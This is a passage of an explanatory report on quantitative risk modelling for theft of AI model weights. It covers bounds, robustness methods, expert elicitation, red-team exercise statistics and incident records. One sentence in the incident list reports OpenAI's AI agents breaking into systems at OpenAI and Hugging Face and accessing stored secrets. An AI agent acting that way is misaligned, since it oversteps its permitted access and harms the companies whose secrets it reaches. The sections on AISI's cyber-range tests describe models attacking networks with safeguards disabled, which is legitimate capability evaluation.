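The theft probability is 0.02% with all four inputs at the bottom of their ranges and 12% with all four at the top. Raising any input raises the result, so the extremes must lie at the ends of the ranges, and the analyst only has to check 16 combinations of endpoints to see which endpoints matter.

Three of the 16 combinations exceed the tolerance. All three have both inner steps at 0.5 and at least one outer step at 0.7. Nobody has said how likely each combination is, so 3 in 16 is not the probability that the risk is intolerable.

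If one inner step stays at 0.2, the result is only 4.9% even with the other inner step at 0.5 and both outer steps at 0.7. The developer could therefore keep the worst case below the tolerance by showing that either inner step is no higher than 0.2. Better evidence about the outer steps would help much less.

Models with more than one route need extra care if software calculates the ranges. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) warns about formulas in which the same uncertain number appears twice. For example, the chance that at least one of two independent routes works is a + b − ab. If a and b each range from 0.2 to 0.6, software that handles each term separately returns a range of 0.04 to 1.16, which includes impossible probabilities. The equivalent formula 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) uses each number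 once and gives the correct range, 0.36 to 0.84.

### Relaxing independence

Each of the four probabilities should be conditional on success at the earlier steps. But an analyst may take one figure from a test of the network and another from a separate test of the storage system, and neither test shows how success at one step affects the next. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

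Suppose the syndicate gains its foothold by stealing an administrator's account, and this raises the chance of success at each of the three later steps to 0.6. The theft probability becomes

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 10.8%

That is more than twice the tolerance, even though the foothold is no easier to gain. If only one foothold in ten is of this kind and the later steps keep their original values for the rest, the theft probability is 2.0%, still double the original figure.

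Safety engineers call this problem common-cause failure. For instance, a fire can disable both a pump and its backup. In engineering practice, such failures can often dominate random hardware failures, according to a handbook on fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine) cited by Ferson and colleagues.

Sometimes the analyst has an overall success rate for each step and no idea how the steps are related. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 how much these rates reveal on their own:

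max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all steps succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

For the running example, this gives a range of 0 to 20%. The theft probability would be 20% if a fifth of all campaigns came from teams that could pass every step, and no other team could pass either inner step. It would be zero if no team able to obtain the privileges could also get past the controls, perhaps because the two steps require different skills. Narrowing the range requires some information about the dependence between the steps.

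An analyst who is confident that success at one step never makes another step harder can raise the lower limit to the product of the steps' success rates, which narrows the range to 1–20%. That assumption is reasonable for skill, since a team that is good at one step is probably good at the next, but less so if noisy early steps alert the defenders. If the analyst knows neither how the steps depend on each other nor their success rates, and uses the staff's ranges for the rates, the upper limit rises to 50%.

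A correlation coefficient, r, is another way to describe how two steps are related. For steps with probabilities a and b, the chance that both succeed is

ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The probability that both inner steps succeed is 0.04 + 0.16r, where r is their correlation. If the outer steps stay at 0.5 regardless, a correlation of 0.25 doubles the theft probability to 2%, and a perfect correlation raises it to 5%, which equals the tolerance. Correlation between the inner steps alone therefore can't push the risk above it. The analyst should also check which correlations are possible. The lowest here is −0.25, so entering −1 gives a negative probability.

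### Changing the model's structure

The next test is to change the structure of the modelled attack route. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, distinguish cases where an attacker can try every available technique from cases where the attacker must pick one. Suppose there are two independent ways to obtain the privileges, each with a 0.2 chance of working. If a syndicate must choose one, the step's probability is 0.2 and the theft probability stays at 1%. If it can try both, the step's probability rises to 0.36 and the theft probability to 1.8%.

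Repeated attempts can have a larger effect. With three independent tries at each inner step, the chance of passing each step rises from 0.2 to 0.49, and the theft probability reaches 6%, assuming a failed try doesn't alert anyone. If instead the original estimates ignored a one-in-five chance at every step that the security team would notice and remove the intruder, accounting for it lowers the theft probability to 0.4%.

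The analyst can also add a route that skips some of the steps. The syndicate might bribe an employee who already has the necessary privileges, leaving only the controls around the weights and the copying. If an employee takes the bribe, this route succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If the syndicate has a one-in-ten chance of finding an employee who will take it, the total theft probability is about 2%.

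These tests cover only the structures that someone thinks to try, so a risk missing from every version of the model stays missing.

### Finding the break-even point

Break-even analysis runs the calculation backwards, starting from the tolerance. If both inner steps have the same probability x and the outer steps stay at 0.5, the theft probability reaches 5% when

0.5 × x × x × 0.5 = 0.05

so x = √0.2, or about 0.45. The same method works for any of the other changes:

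| What changes | Original value | Value at which the risk reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One inner step | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Both inner steps | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Both inner steps, with the outer steps at 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| All four steps, in the same proportion | As estimated | 50% higher |
| Share of footholds that raise the later steps to 0.6 | None | 41% |
| Chance of successfully bribing an employee | None | 40% |

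The decision-maker now needs to know only whether a syndicate could plausibly pass both inner steps nearly half the time, and no longer needs a distribution for them. A security engineer can argue about this with reference to particular systems. The developer has a decent case for passing if the staff can give good reasons why a syndicate could not do this, but not if they can say only that 0.45 seems high.

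In this example, the verdict survives any single error in the four inputs, but not if all four should be half as high again.

### Methods for deep uncertainty

Three more formal methods extend these tests to cases where experts can't agree on a distribution.

A probability box, or p-box, suits an analyst who knows something about a quantity's distribution but not enough to draw a single curve. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, define it as a pair of curves that enclose every cumulative distribution the quantity might have. A cumulative distribution gives the chance that a quantity is no higher than each possible value. They took the idea from Williamson and Downs, who in 1990 introduced such bounds, along with algorithms for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing quantities described by them.

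Suppose the analyst accepts a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10 for the theft probability, but can place the median only between 0.5% and 2%. The 95th percentile in the p-box then lies between 5% and 20%. The chance that the theft probability exceeds 5% is between 5% and 26%, whereas the single lognormal curve used earlier put that chance at 12.5%.

A p-box gets wider as the analyst assumes less. If the analyst trusts only the mean theft probability of 2.7%, the chance of exceeding the 5% tolerance is at most 2.7/5, or 54%, by Markov's inequality. An analyst who trusts only the ranges for the four steps can conclude that the theft probability is between 0.02% and 12%, but the chance that it exceeds the tolerance could be anything from 0 to 100%.

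The output bounds are guaranteed to contain the true result only if the input bounds contain the true inputs. Ferson and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the inputs is probably the easiest way to get them and the hardest to defend.

Robust decision making begins with the available choices. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND book, recommends looking for near-term actions that hold up across a vast range of plausible futures, instead of predicting which future will happen. *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2006) describes using computer programs to help find such actions.

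Analysts often compare strategies by their regret, the difference between a strategy's loss in a given future and the loss from the best available strategy in that future. Let a theft cost 100 units and refusing to go ahead cost 5, as the 5% tolerance implies. Suppose the developer could also spend 1 unit on stronger controls that halve the probability of each inner step. The expected losses are:

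| Strategy | If the risk is 0.02% | If it is 1% | If it is 12% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 0.02 | 1.0 | 12.3 | 8.2 |
| Refuse | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Strengthen the controls, then go ahead | 1.0 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 1.0 |

Going ahead now is slightly better at the central estimate, but strengthening the controls is never more than 1 unit worse than the best choice. The method produces a comparison like this one and identifies the conditions under which each strategy does badly. It still assumes that the list of futures includes the ones that matter and that the strategies work as described. If the stolen administrator's account would get the syndicate past the new controls too, the developer could spend the extra unit and still face a 12% risk.

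A strategy can also include instructions for changing course. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a safety valve, which makes sure emissions fall but limits the cost. An AI developer could go ahead with stronger controls and agree beforehand to withdraw the weights from customers' machines if later evidence put either inner step above 0.3.

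Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, measures how much error a decision can withstand. The analyst starts with a best estimate and puts ranges around it that widen as a number h increases. The output is the largest h at which the worst case still meets the requirement, which Ben-Haim calls the robustness of the decision. If each step in the running example could be higher than its estimate by a fraction h, the limit is

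1% × (1 + h)⁴ = 5%

so h is about 0.5. This is the same 50% that appears in the break-even table. Info-gap analysis applies the idea to every option, so that a decision-maker can choose the one that tolerates the most error.

The method does not measure how likely a 50% error is. It also assumes that the best estimate is a sensible starting point. If the analyst had started with 0.4 for both inner steps, the theft probability would have been 4% and the robustness only about 0.06.

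A sceptic could reasonably object that these methods only move the judgement from choosing a distribution to choosing a range. If the staff had capped the inner steps at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the worst case would have been 4.4%, and the developer would have passed. As under a percentile rule, developers have a reason to report narrow ranges, and a regulator who wants to refuse can choose wide ones.

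The reply is that people can argue more productively about the end of a range than about the shape of a curve. One documented case of a syndicate getting past similar controls may be enough to show that a cap is too low. Break-even analysis also shows which disagreements matter. Two experts who disagree about whether the inner steps have a probability of 0.05 or 0.25 can stop arguing, because the developer passes either way. This is a good reply when the evidence can keep the range on one side of the break-even point. Otherwise, someone still has to judge how likely the bad end of the range is, and none of the three methods provides that probability.

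### SaferAI's nine models

SaferAI's models show how AI risk analysts handle uncertainty in practice. The models estimate how much AI increases the yearly damage from cyberattacks such as phishing, ransomware, sabotage and espionage. They do not cover the theft of model weights, but they use a chain of conditional steps similar to one for modelling theft.

Each of the nine models multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Murray and colleagues first estimated these factors without AI, using published data and expert review. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench (hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (real software vulnerabilities).

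For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, the researchers put these questions to human experts. They approached 43 experts and recruited nine. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. The experts then discussed their answers and gave a second set. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, this took 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values.

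To combine the estimates, Murray and colleagues fitted a distribution to each one and used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for every input and calculates the result. In each run, they took all the values from a single expert, so that a pessimist's high estimates stayed together. Suppose one expert puts both inner steps of the running example at 0.4 and another puts both at 0.1. Keeping each expert's answers together gives an average theft probability of 2.1%, while mixing answers from different experts gives 1.6%.

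Expected damage rose with the best AI systems of October 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states. The simulated experts thought that AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the mean. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore came from lower reported uncertainty.

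The simulated experts' estimates were a poor guide to total risk. In the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts', a difference that comparing only the probabilities would have missed.

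Human experts were not consistently good at judging their own uncertainty either. Someone far from the group's average should usually give a wider range than someone close to it. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between distance from the average and width of range for each expert, and found values from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. They point out that the whole group could also be far from the truth.

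All four factors contributed similar amounts of uncertainty, unlike in the running example, where one factor accounted for most of it. Better data on any one factor would therefore not reduce the total much.

The models are also limited because they treat each step as a complete success or failure, hold defences constant while attackers improve, and rely on public data that mostly describes successful attacks. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers. In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic that ranges and Monte Carlo simulation can support high-confidence claims about total risk. Such claims depend on the ranges being wide enough, because any overconfidence in the ranges carries through the simulation to the result.

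### Berkeley's Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, January 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to judge whether AI has made a cyber risk intolerable. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each uncertain factor is a node with several possible states. An arrow from one node to another means the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second's states. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, though with a simple structure.

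This is a natural way to represent the stolen administrator's account. A node for the type of foothold would have two states, "administrator" with probability 0.1 and "ordinary" with probability 0.9, and arrows to the three later steps. The network gives the same theft probability as before, 2.0%. We can also use it to infer the likely cause of a theft. Although only one foothold in ten gives the syndicate an administrator's account, those footholds lead to 55% of the successful thefts, so protecting administrators' accounts should be a priority.

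Jackson and colleagues suggest the same kinds of tests as the procedure above. An analyst can vary the probabilities at the start of the network, see which ones change the final risk most, and set limits on individual factors before the total becomes intolerable.

Jackson and colleagues' worked example is a network for phishing, which connects factors such as an AI system's command of language and the quality of a company's email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. It illustrates the structure but doesn't estimate the risk numerically. They gather evidence that could inform such a network, including an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in automated phishing emails, about the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. But they found no standard method for turning results like these into probabilities for the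 nodes.

A network makes dependence explicit but requires more numbers. A node with three arrows leading into it, each from a node with four states, requires a separate set of probabilities for each of 64 combinations. Jackson and colleagues accept that there may not be enough data to fill in a complex network, and that security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports to increase demand for their products. They also say analysts must regularly review the network's structure as well as its numbers.

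They prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulation typically needs historical data. This overstates the difference, since SaferAI used simulation to run its Bayesian networks and filled many gaps in the data with expert judgement, so both approaches end up relying on the same scarce experts.

### Many small estimates or one direct estimate

An analyst could skip the modelling and ask security experts for the yearly probability of theft. People who work on AI risk disagree about which approach is more accurate.

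Supporters of direct estimates argue that experts can account for things that a chain of steps leaves out, such as attackers trying more often if the first thefts are profitable, or a developer improving its defences after a near miss. They also distrust the agreement that narrow questions produce. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the analyst who chose the model has hidden that disagreement.

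Supporters of small estimates reply that experts who answer a broad question may be imagining different attacks. One might imagine a bribed employee and another a flaw in the storage software, and their answers would differ even if they agreed about both attacks. Unlike a single number, a detailed model also shows which defence to improve. *Uncertain Judgements*, a standard textbook on obtaining probabilities from experts, cites studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question down improved the answers. Those studies are old, and none concerned AI.

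The accuracy of the multiplied estimate depends on whether the errors in the small estimates cancel out. Suppose each of the four steps has a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 2. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error factor for the product is 4. If they all go the same way, it is 2⁴, or 16. A direct estimate with an error factor of 10 would be less accurate than the product in the first case and more accurate in the second. Experts who share the same training and read the same incident reports are likely to make some of the same errors, so the multiplied estimate probably has less of an advantage than it would if the errors were independent.

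The two approaches also work well together, because a disagreement between them can reveal a gap in the model. If experts put the yearly risk at 6% but their estimates for the four steps multiply to 1%, the analyst can ask them to describe the theft they had in mind. They may describe a route that the four steps don't cover, such as a stolen administrator's account or a bribed employee.

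## Upper bounds from attack tests and incident records

Experts and models can share the same mistakes, so a decision-maker also needs evidence that comes from neither. In an attack exercise, a company pays professionals to try to steal its weights, or a harmless substitute file, and records whether they succeed. Companies also have a record of real thefts, or of years without one. Either kind of data can give an upper confidence bound on the risk without estimates of the four steps in the running example.

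### Exercises with no breaches

Let p be the probability that one exercise ends in a breach. If the exercises are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 exercises without a breach, the upper bound on the breach rate is 13.9%. If the true rate were any higher, a company would get through 20 exercises unbreached less than 5% of the time. This doesn't make 13.9% a likely value, since a rate of 1% fits the clean record much better.

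For small p, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Clean exercises | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 14 | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A company therefore needs 59 clean exercises to support a claim that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to support a claim that it is below the modelled 1%. The figure of 59 also appeared in the rule for stored reactor fuel, which uses the same algebra.

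A company with good security may still be breached in an exercise. If its true breach rate is 1% per exercise, it has a 45% chance of at least one breach in 59 exercises, and a single breach raises the upper bound back above 5%.

### Exercises with some breaches

If k of the n exercises succeed, the analyst finds the value of p that gives a 5% chance of k or fewer successes. This is the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval. One breach in 20 exercises gives a bound of 21.6%. To get the bound below 5%, a company needs 59 exercises with no breaches, or 93 with one.

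The interval is wide when there are few trials. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports tests of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. An early version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts (two-sided 95% interval 7–65%) and a later version in 6 of 10 (26–88%). If the two versions were equally capable, chance would give the later one six or more of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The later version may well be better, but these 20 attempts are weak evidence of it.

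The bound is also valid only if the company reports every exercise. A company with a true failure rate of 10% has a 12% chance of passing 20 exercises in a row. If it runs five batches of 20, it has a 48% chance of passing every exercise in at least one batch. If it reports only that batch, the bound of 13.9% is not valid. A regulator who uses such a bound should require the company to register the number of exercises beforehand.

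### From one exercise to a year of attacks

Each exercise represents one campaign, but the tolerance in the running example covers a whole year. With one campaign a year, 59 clean exercises are enough. With three independent campaigns a year, each must have at most a 1.7% chance of success to keep the yearly risk below 5%, and showing that takes 176 clean exercises.

Testing a single step can take much less work. The running example's worst case stays under the tolerance if either inner step has a probability of no more than 0.2. The developer could give testers the privileges they would have after the second step and ask them to get past the controls around the weights. If all 14 attempts failed, the upper bound on that step's probability would be 19.3%. Running 14 short exercises is realistic, but the developer would still be relying on its staff's ranges for the other three steps, and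 on the four-step route being the only one.

### What the bound assumes about the testers and the system

Twenty exercises may amount to fewer than 20 independent trials. Suppose four teams run five exercises each, and each team tries much the same thing every time. If a team's five results always agree, the company has only four independent trials, and the bound rises from 13.9% to 53%.

The system also has to stay the same throughout the exercises. At one exercise a month, 59 exercises take almost five years, and any AI developer's network will change in that time. If only the last 12 exercises tested anything like the current system, the bound is 22%. Running many exercises at once would avoid this problem, but it would put the security staff on alert, which real attackers try not to do.

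The hardest assumption to meet is that the testers are as good as the attacker. RAND allows a crime syndicate $1 million for an operation, so 59 realistic exercises at that budget could cost $59 million. It allows the most capable states $1 billion. Nobody will run 59 exercises at that budget, so this method cannot show that the risk from those attackers is below 5%.

Most companies would also forbid their testers to bribe or threaten employees, so a clean test record provides no bound on theft by those methods. The analyst has to add the risk from them separately. If the permitted methods have a bound of 5% and bribery adds an independent 1%, the total is 5.95%, which is over the tolerance.

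An upper bound based on failed attacks by weaker testers does not apply to a stronger attacker, because those failures do not show how much more likely the stronger attacker is to succeed. If the attacker is twice as likely to succeed as the testers, the bound of 13.9% becomes 28%, but the exercises cannot establish that the ratio is two, or even that it is below fifty.

### The UK institute's hardest network

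The ratio can be very large. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated computer networks to see whether the models can attack them without human help. Its newest and hardest network, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike in earlier networks, did not deliberately leave a way in.

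AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold for much longer.

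The formula for clean exercises also gives a lower bound on a model's success rate when every run succeeds. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% lower bound is 0.05^(1/12), or 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, which gives a lower bound of 76%. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run, and counting that run as a failure would lower the bound to 66%.

Suppose a company owned this network and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, had failed to breach it in 59 tests. The company could have claimed an upper bound of 5% on the breach rate, and the claim would have been correct for that model. But by mid-November, AISI was testing a model with a success rate of at least 78% on the same network. No plausible allowance for stronger attackers would have raised the bound from 5% to 78%.

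Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, found a smaller jump between two of the same models. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Sol solved 34 of 226 security challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. If the challenges are treated as a random sample of similar ones, the upper bound on Sol's success rate is about 20%, but GPT-6 Astra solved 38%.

AISI's result is about these models under particular conditions, and it does not give the probability of theft from a real developer. Some of the conditions made the attack easier:

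- AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit the models' help with hacking in public use. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on.
- The network had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders and responding. As Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes, some of the usual protections in Windows were also off for technical reasons.
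- A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

Other conditions may have made it harder. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so there were fewer ways in. The models had no internet access and no human to steer them. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and acknowledges that even Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. A company that treated Sol's failures as an upper bound on its ability would therefore also have been assuming that AISI's tests had brought out Sol's best performance.

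The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, which corresponds roughly to the second step in the running example, obtaining privileges. The test provides little evidence about the first step because of the configuration mistake, and the models did not have to copy terabytes of data without being noticed. An analyst could reasonably use the result to question a probability of 0.2 for the second step, but should not replace the whole 1% with 78%.

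GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, well within the $1,000 that RAND's attacker classes allow for a hobbyist. A hobbyist can't normally use the model without its safeguards, but openly downloadable models give attackers more freedom. In 2025, AISI found these models 6 to 10 months behind the best models in its hacking tests, and it has since measured a smaller gap. It cautions that these measurements don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability. Still, a bound against "crime syndicates" probably has a useful life of months, because the syndicates' tools improve even if their budgets don't grow.

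Cheap AI attackers let defenders afford many exercises. At $168 each, 59 runs would cost about $10,000, although failed runs could cost more if they use up their whole budget. A developer could repeat the test whenever a stronger model appears. Each series without a successful attack would put an upper bound on the success rate of that model, used in that way, but a human team could still do better.

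### Years without a theft

The calculation for incident records is almost the same. Suppose thefts happen at a constant average rate of λ per company-year, meaning one company observed for one year. The chance of no thefts in T company-years is e^(−λT), and setting this to 5% gives

λ = 3.00 / T

Ten company-years without a theft therefore give an upper bound of about 0.30 thefts per company per year, or at most a 26% chance that a company has at least one theft in a year. Lowering that upper bound to below 5% would take about 58 company-years without a theft.

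This assumes that companies notice every theft. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place and has good reason to keep quiet. If companies notice only a fraction d of thefts, the rate of noticed thefts is dλ, and the bound becomes

λ = 3.00 / (d × T)

If only a third of thefts would be noticed, the upper bound for ten company-years rises to 0.90 thefts a year, or a 59% chance of at least one theft in a year. The one-third figure is an assumption, and we cannot estimate the real share from the incident record because it leaves out the thefts nobody noticed.

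A company can estimate d by having testers copy out a dummy file 20 times without telling the security staff, and counting how often the staff notice. If they notice 7 times, the best estimate of d is 35%, but the 95% lower bound is only 18%, which gives a theft rate of up to 1.7 a year. Because either bound could be wrong, the combined figure has a guaranteed confidence of only 90%. It also assumes that the testers are as stealthy as real thieves.

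Public records also miss thefts that companies notice but do not disclose. If companies notice a third of thefts and disclose half of those, an outside observer's upper bound after ten clean company-years is 1.8 thefts per company per year. Delays hide thefts too. Watching ten companies for one year provides ten company-years of data, but misses any theft that takes more than a year to come to light.

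Pooling companies also hides differences between them. A year without incidents at ten companies limits their average rate to 0.30, but one of them could have a rate of 3.0 if the other nine had a rate of zero. The average is therefore weak evidence that the developer with the weakest security has a low rate.

### Known leaks and disputed cases

RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of model weights by 2024, and "arguably two", citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024. In both cases, the weights came from copies that the company had given to outsiders. Meta had shared its model with researchers, and Mistral had shared an older model with an early customer. Fifty-nine unsuccessful test attacks on either company's main network would not have measured the risk of leaks through copies held by outsiders.

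Several incidents in 2026 look similar but should not be added to the count on the available evidence:

- In April, Fortune (2026) covered a report that a group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems. Using a model in this way does not require a copy of its weights.
- Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code. This was a confirmed leak, but of software.
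- In September, Mistral denied a new breach after someone offered its code for sale. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, reports that the code closely resembled material from a leak in May.
- OpenAI's own AI agents broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). That is a serious intrusion, but access to secrets does not establish that weights were copied.

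Many accusations of "model theft" concern distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in September 2026. Anthropic had already made similar accusations, which OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls "theft". But a company that distils a model sends it questions through the ordinary service and never obtains the weights. Counting these cases would inflate the theft rate, because none of the four steps in the running example describes them.

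The 3.00 in the formula rises to 4.74 if the record contains one theft and 6.30 if it contains two. For example, two thefts in 20 company-years would give an upper bound of 0.31 a year, about the same as no thefts in ten company-years. If only a third of thefts are discovered, the bound rises to 0.94 a year.

Both figures are far above the 5% tolerance, but a record too short to confirm a low estimate can still contradict one. If the yearly probability of theft by anyone were 1% per company, the chance of thefts in two or more of 20 company-years would be only 1.7%. An analyst who saw two would have good reason to doubt the 1%. The Meta and Mistral leaks do not contradict the 1% in the running example, which covers only break-ins by a crime syndicate. They are evidence against any model that puts the total risk that low while leaving out the people to whom the developer has given a copy.

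## How far risk models have understated risk

A model of break-ins to a developer's own network would not have covered the Meta and Mistral leaks. If risk models usually understate risk, a modelled 1% is probably too low, and the decision-maker should raise it before comparing it with the tolerance. If they overstate risk about as often, raising every estimate would make the typical estimate less accurate.

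### Reasons to expect low estimates of theft

RAND thinks current assessments of the risk of weight theft may be too low, partly because attackers know methods that defenders do not. Its study gives examples of attacks that states developed years or decades before anyone else discovered them. Leaving an attack route out of a model can only lower the modelled probability of theft, while leaving out a defence can only raise it. But a developer usually knows which defences it has installed, while attackers keep their methods secret, so the model is more likely to be missing a route than a defence.

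New attack methods also appear after the analyst has finished the risk model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that their 2026 catalogue of 44 attack methods is not exhaustive, because attackers keep developing new ones. Their catalogue includes leaks through AI coding assistants, which RAND's 2024 catalogue does not list. The two catalogues cover different assets, so this difference is only weak evidence of how fast the list of threats to model weights is growing.

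RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate advanced attacks. According to RAND, most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed also said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

That conclusion depends on how the analyst uses the public record. Suppose attackers mount 1,000 campaigns and 80 succeed, but only 10 campaigns become public, 8 of them successes. An analyst who takes both the number of campaigns and the success rate from the public record will expect 8 thefts, a tenth of the true number. An analyst who instead counts all 1,000 campaigns in developers' own logs and applies the public success rate of 80% will expect 800, ten times the true number.

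RAND's last main reason is that states can reuse attack tools they have already paid for. Analysts often judge an attack's feasibility by its price, for example $500,000 to buy or develop a way of taking over a computer through its Chrome browser. Using the tool again costs much less, so dividing a state's budget by the full price understates how many attacks it can afford.

Risk analysts in other fields have found that estimates can also be too low because people often build a model to show that a system is safe enough. According to Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, analysts may concentrate on the parts they can model with the least uncertainty, because reviewers find those more convincing, and they do less modelling once the answer looks good enough. To reach that answer, they may also have to rely on safeguards that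 only just work. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told nuclear plant operators to look for weaknesses, it set no official target for core damage frequency, but most operators reported values comfortably below the target they thought it had in mind. The plants may really have been that safe, but the results would look the same if analysts had stopped when they had a good enough number.

Even honest and unbiased estimates will be too low for the unsafe developers who pass. Suppose 100 developers each have a true yearly theft probability of 10%, the limit is 5%, and their estimates are too high as often as too low, with an error factor of 10. About 31 developers will pass, all with estimates that are too low. This is a reason to doubt a pass, but it doesn't show that models understate risk on average, because the same errors also make some safe developers fail.

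### The Space Shuttle

The most detailed attempt to measure omitted risk comes from Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. They compared modelled risks with later experience in spaceflight, nuclear power and other fields. For the Space Shuttle, they collected estimates of the probability of losing the crew on one flight:

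| Estimate | Probability of losing the crew |
|---|---|
| 1982, engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983, with more use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995, NASA's first in-house risk model, of limited scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998, unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010, full risk models | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Later reconstruction for the first flight, in 1981 | 1 in 12 |

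NASA analysts reconstructed the risk of each launch by adjusting the last full risk model, which included the lessons of the Challenger and Columbia accidents, to the Shuttle's design and operation at the time. Their result for the first flight is 83 to 830 times the 1982 estimate.

That ratio reflects both omitted risk and poor analysis, because the 1982 estimate was little more than a guess. Benjamin and colleagues therefore also estimated what a detailed risk model could have shown before the accidents. One of them took the reconstructed model and substituted present-day probabilities for the two causes of the Shuttle losses, booster rocket failure and debris striking the craft during ascent. By this measure, the actual risk before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, was about five times what a detailed model could have shown. Before the 87th flight, it was about three times.

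Both numbers in each of these ratios come from models. NASA had no detailed risk model before the Challenger accident, and nobody knows whether an analyst in 1986 would have chosen the values that Benjamin and colleagues used.

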